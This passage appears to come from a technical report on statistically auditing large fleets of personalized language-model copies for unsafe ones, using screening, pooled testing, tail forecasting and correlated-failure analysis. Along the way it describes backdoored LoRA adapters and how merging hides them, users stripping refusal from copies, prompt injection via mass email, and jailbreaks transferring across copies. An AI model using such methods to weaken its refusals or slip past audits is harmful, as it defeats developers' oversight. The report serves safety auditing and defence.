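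Testing all the flagged copies makes more sense than aiming only for the most precise estimate, because it finds the unsafe ones among them and gives up little precision. For the most precise estimate from the same total number of tests, the allocation rule for strata would give each flagged copy about 20 times an unflagged copy's chance of selection. The auditor would then test only two-thirds of the flagged copies, and the standard deviation would fall only from 25.5 to 25.0.

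Every copy must have some chance of selection. If the auditor tests only flagged copies, the estimate will be 80 every time, because the audit will always omit the other 20 unsafe copies. If the chance is very small, a single copy can change the estimate too much. For example, if the copies with the lowest screen scores each have a 1 in 5,000 chance of selection, finding one unsafe copy among them adds 5,000 to the estimate. With a minimum chance of 1%, no single copy can add more than 100.

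False alarms also count more in the unflagged group. A 1% false positive rate would produce about 295 false alarms in 29,500 tests. Each would count as 33.6 copies, adding about 9,900 to the estimated number of unsafe copies, so the auditor has to confirm each alarm before counting it. Copies that the auditor adds later, for example after a user complains, don't belong in the calculation because their chance of selection is unknown.

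Tax authorities face a similar choice between pursuing likely offenders and measuring how common offenses are. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service selects tax returns to audit. The results suggest that the agency could recover more revenue by focusing on returns with larger understatements of tax, while still keeping an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers. The method lets the agency choose how much of the estimate's precision to give up for more revenue.

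### Measuring the screen's sensitivity

To measure the screen's sensitivity, the auditor has to find unsafe copies without relying on the screen. One way is to test a random sample of the whole fleet and check how many of the unsafe copies in it the screen had flagged, but this requires a very large sample. A sample of 30,000 would include only about three unsafe copies. If the screen had flagged two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 9% to 99%. Measuring the sensitivity to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 unsafe copies, and therefore about 600,000 random tests.

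The two-phase audit is more efficient because the auditor already knows how many flagged copies are unsafe and has to estimate only the number missed:

sensitivity = 80/(80 + missed)

If perfect tests of 29,500 unflagged copies find none unsafe, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the screen missed at most about 99 unsafe copies. Its sensitivity is then at least 80/179, or 45%. If the tests find one unsafe copy, the best estimate is 34 missed copies and a sensitivity of 70%, but the lower limit on sensitivity falls to about a third.

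Planting unsafe copies measures the screen's sensitivity more precisely, but only for the kinds of copies planted. The developer trains some copies to be unsafe, adds their adapters to the files the screen will read, and keeps the copies out of service. If the screen flags 160 of 200 planted copies, its sensitivity to that kind of copy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The developer can repeat the test whenever the screen changes, and can check the behavioral test in the same way. The auditor has to leave the planted copies out of the fleet's results, since 200 of them would triple the number of unsafe copies in the example.

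However, real unsafe copies may not resemble the planted ones. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), for example, tests its detector on adapters poisoned using the same recipes as the calibration adapters, so the measured sensitivity applies only to those kinds of backdoor.

A mismatch between the planted copies and the real unsafe ones can cause a large error. Suppose users deliberately removed refusal from 40 of the 100 unsafe copies, and ordinary data weakened it in the other 60. The screen catches 95% of the first kind and 20% of the second, so it flags 38 + 12 = 50 unsafe copies. If the developer planted only copies with deliberately removed refusal, the auditor would assume a sensitivity of 95%, divide 50 by 0.95 and conclude that the screen had missed about three unsafe copies, when it had missed 50.

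A random sample of the unflagged copies can expose this mistake. If three unsafe copies remained, 29,500 tests would have a 9% chance of finding at least one, and if 50 remained, the chance would be 78%. The developer can also plant more realistic copies by training on data from consenting users and adding the kinds of harmless but unusual examples that Guan and colleagues found to weaken safety. Some of the planted copies should be just above the failure-rate threshold, because a screen that catches only extreme cases would otherwise look better than it is.

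### Testing copies in pools

Pooled testing is another way to reduce the number of expensive tests. Robert Dorfman, later an economist at Harvard, proposed it in 1943 for finding syphilis among US Army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from k people and tests the mixture once. If the result is negative, all k people are clear. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately. With perfect tests, the expected number of tests per person is

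1/k + 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

The first term is each person's share of the pooled test. The rest is the probability that the pool is positive, in which case each member needs another test. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, groups of 32 need 0.031 + 0.032, or about 0.063 tests per person, 94% fewer than testing everyone individually. For prevalence π, the best group size is about 1/√π.

If the same method worked on copies of a model, the savings would be dramatic.

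| Copies to test | Best pool size | Tests per copy | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | about 100 | 0.020 | about 20,000 |
| Flagged copies | 12 | 0.175 | about 1,760 |
| Unflagged copies | about 220 | 0.009 | about 8,900 |

Pooled testing would find all 100 unsafe copies in the fleet with about 20,000 tests, which is fewer than random sampling would need just to establish an upper limit on how many there are. Screening the copies first and pooling each resulting group separately would reduce the total to about 10,700. Both figures assume that a pool with even one unsafe copy always tests positive.

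### Merging adapters into a pool

A developer can pool adapters, as labs pool blood samples, by averaging their weight differences and testing the result as one model. In an average of 32 adapters, each acts at 1/32 of its normal strength, which may hide a fault.

Zhou and Rodolà (2026) measured this kind of dilution in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used adapters trained on bad medical advice, which had also made the models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The next table shows how much of this broader harm remained after merging with one other adapter, either a benign one or one trained on risky financial advice, which had caused the same broader harm.

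| Base model and second adapter | Second adapter is 10% of the mix | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, benign | 78% | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, same fault | 89% | 84% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign | 77% | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same fault | 92% | 86% | 92% |

Mixing a faulty adapter equally with one benign adapter almost eliminated the broader harm. The harm remained when both adapters had the fault, so a pooled test might detect a problem that most of the pooled copies share. But pooling saves the most tests when faults are rare, and then an unsafe copy will usually be pooled only with safe ones, which could hide its fault.

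The bad medical advice faded more slowly than the broader harm. With a 40% share of the benign adapter, the Qwen model kept 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the broader harm. An auditor who asked only general questions could therefore clear a pool that still gave dangerous medical advice. TIES, a merging method that trims small changes and resolves conflicts between adapters, hid the broader harm more than simple averaging did.

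The experiment scaled the benign adapters to match the size of the harmful one. In one test without this scaling, a retrieval adapter making up only 10% of the mix removed both kinds of harm. In a fleet, one heavily trained copy might similarly hide the faults of every other copy in its pool.

Backdoors can survive a little more dilution by clean models. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) proposed merging models to remove backdoors. They averaged a small backdoored text classifier with clean ones. For a trigger made of rare words, the attack still worked 78% to 99.5% of the time with one clean classifier, but only 13.1% with three. This drop helps a defender who wants to disable a backdoor, but it makes the backdoor harder for an auditor to find.

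Adding the weight differences at full strength would avoid this dilution, but the combined change can damage the model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after checking that each was made for that model and had a measurable effect. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on a math benchmark and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a programming benchmark. In a related experiment, including an adapter made for an earlier version of the base model roughly doubled the drop in math accuracy, so a developer would have to pool copies separately by base version.

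Even relevant adapters can interfere with each other. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) merged up to five adapters that together held the knowledge needed to answer each question, and answer quality fell with every adapter added. Neither study measured refusal, but both suggest that a large pool could behave badly even if all its members were safe. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, also found that adapters can test as safe individually but be unsafe once merged. Testing the members separately would clear such a pool, but these false alarms would reduce the savings from pooling.

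### The closest experiments

No one appears to have published an experiment on pooled safety tests of language-model adapters. The closest work is in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight changes to a server. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) used pooled tests to identify participants who had deliberately mislabeled their training data. It put 15 participants into eight overlapping groups of four and tested each group's merged model once. Because the groups overlapped, the pattern of positive results pointed to particular participants. The server had no access to anyone's individual model, which could also help in auditing private copies.

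When the attackers tried to make the model confuse one kind of image with another, the group tests were wrong 5.4% of the time on handwritten digits, 9.2% on everyday objects and 19.5% on skin lesions. The skin data varied most between participants, and some of the apparent errors came from honest participants whose unusual data made the merged model worse. The same could happen in a personalized fleet, which would have many unusual users.

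The method worked well against one attack in which five of the 15 participants labeled horses as deer. Removing the suspects reduced the share of horses mistaken for deer from 38% to 5%. The method also removed some honest participants, and overall accuracy was four percentage points lower than if the server had removed only the attackers. *SMTFL* (2025) also gives every member of a group the same score and deals with unfair blame by moving members into different groups in later rounds.

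These results only weakly support pooling language-model copies. *FedGT* used small image classifiers in groups of four, with up to a third of participants as attackers, whereas a pool of 100 copies from the example fleet would usually contain at most one unsafe copy. A developer could test pooling directly by merging a planted unsafe copy with one, three, seven and 31 ordinary copies, and measuring how often each pool fails. Even pools of four, if reliable, would cut the number of tests by almost three-quarters.

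The developer could also pool the copies' answers instead of their weights. Each copy would answer the same request, and a judge would read 32 answers at once and report whether any was unsafe. This avoids dilution in the weights, but every copy still has to generate an answer, and the judge may overlook one bad answer among 31 good ones.

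## Estimating the worst copies that were never tested

If every copy in a random sample passes, the auditor can put an upper bound on how many unsafe copies the fleet contains, but not on how bad the worst of them is. The tests also measure how close each copy came to failing. If the failure rates of the worst tested copies follow a regular pattern, the auditor could extrapolate it to untested copies.

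*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of estimate for prompts rather than model copies. It used the most dangerous of a few hundred prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of tens of thousands would be.

### A line through the ten highest scores

The method starts with a prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A prompt that has never produced a harmful response may still have a p of 1 in 1,000. Each p becomes a score:

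ψ = −log(−log p)

Here log is the natural logarithm. As p rises from 1% to 10% to 50%, ψ rises from −1.53 to −0.83 to 0.37. Every value of ψ converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can't exceed 100%.

The survival function, S(ψ), is the share of prompts that score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1/1,001 at the highest score and 10/1,001 at the tenth highest. The method fits a straight line to the logarithm of S at the ten highest scores:

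log S(ψ) = aψ + b

One prompt in n scores above the point where S equals 1/n. Solving for that point gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare events such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest of a large number of independent draws follows one of three shapes after rescaling, one of which is the Gumbel distribution. In its tail, each equal increase in score divides the share of prompts that score higher by the same factor, so log S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this shape partly by analogy with how a model's error falls during training. That is a weak argument, and the method is better supported by how well its forecasts matched the results.

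### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking for help with making or using it. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely four Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a generous standard, because a forecast of 2% would count as a success if the true figure was anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

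Across all combinations of test size and forecast size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the worst prompt 34% of the time. A log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

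In another experiment, which more closely resembled a fleet, Jones and colleagues wrote about 100,000 system prompts that turned one model into assistants for different fields, such as sales or medicine. They asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On single questions, the line's average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half that of the log-normal fit. When they combined each assistant's answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well. A copy's failure rate is also an average over many requests, so the line's advantage may be smaller for copies than it was for single questions.

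### The same method applied to copies

Nobody appears to have tested this method on separately fine-tuned copies. The following example is an inference from the work on prompts, and its failure rates are invented.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 copies at random from the fleet of 1,000,000 and measures how often each one complies with harmful requests. The ten highest failure rates are 12%, 9.5%, 8.6%, 7.8%, 7.4%, 7.0%, 6.7%, 6.4%, 6.2% and 6.0%. Converting these rates to scores and fitting the line gives a = −8.31 and b = −13.24. For a million copies, log n is 13.82, so ψₙ is (13.82 − 13.24)/8.31, or 0.07, which converts back to a failure rate of 39%.

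| Number of copies | Forecast for the worst copy |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% |

The auditor can also use the line to estimate how many copies are unsafe. If a copy counts as unsafe when it fails on more than 20% of harmful requests, the line predicts about 93 unsafe copies in a million, although no tested copy failed on more than 12%. Without assuming a tail shape, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests to support an upper bound that low. Fitting the line takes only 1,000, but that is enough only if the tail stays straight.

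The forecast also depends heavily on the worst copy in the sample. If that copy's failure rate had been 10% instead of 12%, the forecast for the worst of a million copies would be 32%. If it had been 16%, the forecast would be 58%.

### What has to be true

The tested copies have to come from the same population as the copies in the forecast, so the auditor has to sample at random from copies with the same base model, training method and date. Even a random sample can miss a small group. If 500 of the million users write in a language that makes their copies less safe, a sample of 1,000 has a 61% chance of including none of them. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the tested prompts differ in kind from those in later use.

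The forecast is reliable only if the same process produces the worst copy in a thousand and the worst in a million. This is plausible if refusal weakens gradually as training data becomes more unusual. Even then, scores far out in the tail may rise faster or more slowly than the line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast tends to be too low if they rise faster and too high if they rise more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on response lengths and toxicity ratings from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts tended to be too high, apparently because the scores approached an upper limit. Copies' scores might have such a limit too, for example if the training method can remove only so much refusal.

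Finally, the auditor has to measure failure rates accurately enough to rank the copies. With 440 prompts, a measured rate of 12% has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, which is enough to change the forecast substantially. Noise also makes some copies look worse than they are. If every copy in the fleet failed on exactly 2% of harmful requests, the highest measured rate among 1,000 copies tested with 440 prompts each would typically be about 4.5%. Extending the line would then give a forecast of about 8% for the worst copy. The auditor can reduce this error by retesting the 50 or so highest-scoring copies with many new prompts and using only the new results for those copies.

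Measuring a low failure rate takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Two copies that look equally safe in a quick test could therefore fail at different rates in a longer one.

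The paper's solution is importance sampling, which makes rare events more common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues shifted a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, sampled k responses from this altered model, and estimated the original model's probability of a harmful response as

p ≈ (1/k) Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of giving that response, and Q(x) is the altered model's. A harmful response that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original counts as 1/100. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method requires access to the weights, which the developer of a fleet has, but the developer would have to check that one way of altering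 the model works for every copy.

Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An auditor should therefore use many wordings of each request, and the same wordings for every copy.

### Corrupted copies form a separate group

The method fails when a few users have deliberately removed refusal from their copies. Suppose the fleet in the worked example also contains 100 copies that comply with 95% of harmful requests. Their failure rates come from a different process, so they can't be estimated from those of the ordinary copies.

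A random sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of including none of the 100 corrupted copies. In that case the line doesn't change. The forecast for the worst copy is still 39%, with only about an 8% chance that any copy exceeds 50%, although about 100 copies do. If the sample includes one corrupted copy, that copy becomes the highest of the ten points and flattens the line. The forecast is then that about 3,000 copies exceed 50%, roughly 30 times the true number.

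Schwarzer and Niekum created a similar situation by telling a small model to keep a password secret and testing it with prompts that tried to extract the password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. They designed the task to make the forecast too low, but the same error occurred with real users' prompts. On WildChat prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated all eleven tested models' highest probability of beginning a response with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

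Fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate reduced the squared forecast error in the password task by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks far less likely. A developer could try similar fine-tuning on the base model before personalization. But later training could undo the change, especially when a user is trying to remove the model's refusals, and nobody has tested whether it would last.

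An auditor can check the line by fitting it to part of a larger sample and comparing the forecast with the worst of the remaining copies. This would reveal a bend in the ordinary tail, but it would reveal the corrupted group only if the sample included at least one of its members. Having a 95% chance of including one takes about 29,500 tests. With that many tests, the auditor could set a limit on prevalence without assuming any tail shape. It is therefore safer to use the line only to forecast how far ordinary copies may drift, and to rely on random sampling and screening to detect deliberate corruption.

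### Searching for rare cases instead of extrapolating

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation on three very small models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token, using tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling involved searching for inputs that produced the token and correcting for the bias this introduced. Extrapolation involved fitting a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extending it into the tail. Both methods did better than ordinary random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

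In a fleet, the equivalent of this search is the two-phase audit, which gives suspicious copies a higher chance of selection and corrects the estimate for it. The comparison gives some reason to improve the screen before relying on extrapolation, although single tokens from tiny models are very different from unsafe copies. However, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate falls to zero. An auditor with a poor screen could likewise test thousands of flagged copies and find no unsafe ones.

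A third approach estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, create variations of them and repeat. The event's probability is the product of the shares that pass each stage. If a tenth pass at each of four stages, the probability is 1 in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive responses, and it worked on models whose weights were not available, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use.

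This approach would be hard to apply to copies because each variation of a bad copy requires inventing a slightly different user's data and training another adapter, whereas a new prompt requires changing only a few words. The resulting probability would also describe the invented users, so the auditor would still have to show that they resemble the real ones.

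## Whether copies of one base fail together

A fleet with no extreme copies can still do great harm in one day if its ordinary copies all fail on the same input. Suppose someone emails a million users the same message, containing hidden instructions for any assistant that reads it. If the instructions work on one copy, they may work on all. Personalization makes copies differ, which could protect some users from such an attack, but it can also produce extreme copies.

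### Two kinds of variation

Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that copy i fails on input x. Averaging over inputs gives the copy's failure rate, pᵢ. Averaging over copies instead gives

θ(x) = [p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + p_N(x)]/N

Copy i fails at an average rate pᵢ over its inputs, and θ(x) is the average share of the fleet that fails when every copy receives input x. If all copies face the same distribution of inputs, pᵢ and θ(x) have the same mean, μ. Wide variation in pᵢ means that some copies fail much more often than the rest, while wide variation in θ(x) means that some inputs make many copies fail at once.

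The next table shows four fleets of 1,000,000 copies, all with a mean failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

| How the copies fail | One input sent to every copy | 1,000 inputs sent to one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at random | 1,000 failures, give or take 32 | about 1 failure |
| All on the same 0.1% of inputs | usually none, otherwise 1,000,000 | about 1 failure |
| Each on its own 0.1% of inputs | 1,000 failures, give or take 32 | about 1 failure |
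| 1,000 copies always, the rest never | 1,000 failures | usually none, otherwise 1,000 |

An audit that compares copies finds nothing unusual when they all share one flaw, because every copy fails at the same rate. If 1,000 copies always fail, comparing inputs doesn't reveal them, because every input causes the same number of failures. Independent failures and private flaws produce the same failure counts, but a copy with a private flaw fails again whenever it receives the same input.

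Let K be the number of copies that fail when all of them receive one random input. If failures are rare and the copies' responses to a given input are independent, its variance is approximately

Var(K) ≈ N²Var(θ) + Nμ

The first term grows with the square of the fleet's size, so even slight shared variation dominates in a large fleet. The margin of 32 failures grows to about 105 if the standard deviation of θ(x) is a tenth of its mean, and to about 1,000 if the standard deviation equals the mean.

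Personalization can make failure rates vary less across inputs but more across copies. Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 copies of a base model that always fails on 0.1% of inputs and never on the rest. After personalization, each of those inputs affects only a random half of the copies, but 100 copies fail on everything. The worst input now causes about 500,000 failures instead of 1,000,000, and the fleet's mean failure rate falls from 0.1% to about 0.06%. But the worst copy's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 100%. This is an improvement if the developer mainly fears mass attacks, but much worse if it fears what one user could do with a fully compliant copy.

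A mass failure also requires the same input to reach many copies. Private requests rarely do, but a popular web page can, and so can a jailbreak (a prompt written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse) posted online.

### Why separately made programs fail together

Software engineers faced a similar problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification and the system uses the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that language models have revived interest in it by making extra versions cheap. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

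Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independence is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Their model treats each version as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write, and θ(x) is the share of those programs that fail on input x. Because the draws are independent, two versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

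Pr(both fail) = E[θ(x)²] = μ² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability μ². The actual probability is μ² plus a variance, which can't be negative, so two versions drawn this way fail together more often than independent ones would unless every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. For independent coins the probability would be 0.25, and the extra 0.01 is the variance of the tails probability across the two conditions.

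The same formula applies to two copies drawn at random from a fleet. Dividing by μ gives the probability that a second copy fails on an input that has already broken the first:

Pr(second fails, given that the first failed) = μ + Var(θ)/μ

For the fleets in the table, this is 0.1% if failures are independent and 100% if all the copies share one flaw.

Failures can be strongly correlated even when they are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. The mean failure rate is about 1 in 5,000, but two versions fail together about 145 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. An engineer would need 17 versions for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

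A developer that used a majority vote of several copies to check each response would face the same problem. If more than half the copies fail on an input, adding more copies to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Reading both kinds of variation from one table

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found that choosing an input and choosing a program play interchangeable roles in this model. An auditor can use this symmetry to study the tail. If one random copy receives two random inputs,

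Pr(fails on both) = E[pᵢ²] = μ² + Var(pᵢ)

So Var(θ) describes how failures gather on particular inputs, and Var(pᵢ) describes how they gather in particular copies.

An auditor can estimate both from a table of test results with a row for each copy and a column for each prompt. Pairs of failures in the same column show which prompts make several copies fail, and pairs in the same row show which copies fail on several prompts. If k of n randomly chosen copies fail on a prompt, k(k − 1)/[n(n − 1)] is an unbiased estimate of θ(x)². The auditor averages this over the prompts and subtracts an estimate of μ² to get the shared variation.

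### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the best-known test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on another million and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

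Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those 1,255 tests, eight versions failed at once.

Counting the pairs of versions that failed the same test in Knight and Leveson's results gives a more direct measure of shared failure. The average failure rate was 0.07%, but when one version failed a test, another version chosen at random had about a 1.8% chance of failing it too, or 26 times the average.

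Many of the students made the same mistakes. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. About half of all the faults involved two or more versions, and the common faults that the researchers first examined appeared in versions from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others. They also suggest that ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones.

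If every copy has the same flaw, an auditor who looks for copies that behave differently from the rest will miss it. The paired comparison with the base model will also miss the flaw if the base model shares it, because a failure in both models cancels out.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the result, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), called the assumption that versions fail independently untenable. It also found clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

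When failures are very rare, testing can't show that copies fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Suppose two copies each fail on 1 in 100,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in 10 billion inputs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that joint failures are no more frequent than that would take about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure.

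### Giving different copies different prompts

Knight and Leveson used a different set of acceptance tests for each program, because a common set could have filtered out the shared faults they wanted to study. An auditor has another reason to vary the prompts between copies. Suppose every copy has a flaw that affects 1 in 1,000 inputs, and the auditor gives 30 random prompts to each of 1,000 copies. If all the copies get the same 30 prompts, the audit has a 3% chance of triggering the flaw. If each copy gets its own 30, the audit covers 30,000 prompts and is almost certain to trigger it.

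The resulting failures will look unrelated, with about 30 copies each failing on a different prompt. To find out whether the copies share a flaw, the auditor has to give each failing prompt to a few other copies. The auditor should also give it to the base model, which is the most likely source of a shared flaw.

A fixed list also creates a problem if the developer retrains copies until they pass. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual versions more reliable but may make them less diverse. In a fleet, the failures left after retraining would be on inputs missing from the list, and those inputs are the same for every copy.

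### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when all the versions come from one population of programs. Littlewood and Miller also considered versions built by deliberately different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has θ_B(x), the probability that a version of each fails on the same input is

E[θ_A(x)θ_B(x)] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose versions built by method A fail on 0.2% of English requests and no others, while versions built by method B fail on 0.2% of French requests and no others. If half of all requests are in each language, both methods have a mean failure rate of 0.1%, but a version built by A and a version built by B never fail on the same request. This is better than independence, under which both would fail on one request in a million. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity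 upon common mode failures* extends the idea to redundant hardware, where the difficulty comes from varying operating environments.

Personalization does not force diversity in this sense, because nobody chooses users' messages to offset the base model's weaknesses. Two users with similar habits may weaken their copies in the same way. To force diversity, a developer could split its users evenly between two bases with different training. A flaw in only one base would then affect at most half the fleet, but the developer would have to build and audit two models. The benefit depends on how differently the two bases fail.

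### Jailbreaks that work on one copy and another

The most direct evidence for language models comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of pretraining text and of how to filter and mix it. Each recipe had three base models with one billion weights each, pretrained separately with different seeds. The researchers gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

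Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another model judged whether each answer was a refusal. A model's profile is the list of its non-refusal rates on the prompts. Chang and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each pair of models' profiles, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What two models share | Correlation of profiles | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
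|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Here "reliably" means at least nine times in ten. The correlations followed the same order in all 25 data recipes. In experiments with smaller models, of 150 million and 300 million weights, models from the same run also agreed more closely than models from different runs.

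Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, standard wordings into which an attacker inserts a harmful request. The most effective template was the same for 67% of model pairs that shared a pretraining run, but for 27% of pairs that shared only a data recipe. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run and 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run of the same recipe.

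Agreement seems to come more from sharing trained weights than from sharing data or a seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and small differences in the processors' arithmetic changed the outcome. Among these three runs, the average correlation between models from different runs was 0.844, much closer to the figure for separate runs than to the figure for models built on the same weights.

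The judge missed many refusals. Its verdicts gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. But the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs remained when two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts.

These results suggest that an attack that reliably breaks one copy in a fleet probably threatens most of the others. A developer that learns of such an attack should try it on the base model and a sample of copies instead of repairing only the copy where it appeared. When the developer replaces the base, it should search for attacks again, because the old ranking may no longer hold.

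The results also suggest that a developer could expect only a limited benefit from dividing users between two bases. By Littlewood and Miller's formula, joint failures exceed the rate expected under independence by the covariance between the two profiles, which is proportional to their correlation if the profiles have the same spread. Moving from a shared pretraining run to separate runs would then reduce that excess by about 18%, and changing the data recipe as well would reduce it by about 21%. These estimates are for jailbreak prompts, many of which are strong enough to break almost any of the models.

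Copies whose failures are highly correlated can still differ in how safe they are. Two copies with failure rates of 1% and 10% can both fail most often on the same prompts. In the experiment, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models broke, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. A fleet can therefore share weak points and still have a tail of copies that fail much more often than the rest. Earlier evidence that overall harmfulness differs between training seeds also suggests this.

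The experiment is an imperfect guide to personalized copies. Its models from one pretraining run learned from the same safety examples in a different order, whereas users supply different data. Diverse personal data might make copies differ more, especially when users write in different languages. But copies in a fleet share the same safety training as well as the same pretraining, which might make them more alike. The models had at most one billion weights, so the correlations may also differ at the sizes developers deploy.

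### What research on monoculture adds

A related literature uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many organizations relying on the same or similar systems. The concern is that one person may then receive the same wrong decision everywhere, such as a rejection from every employer. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same data or models will tend to fail the same people. They measured this by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. For two random copies of one base, this ratio is

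H = 1 + Var(θ)/μ²

Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, but sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results. Linear probing, which trains only a new output layer, consistently produced more joint failure than fine-tuning. The models were older image and text classifiers, so this is only weak evidence that copies fail together more when personalization changes less of the base.

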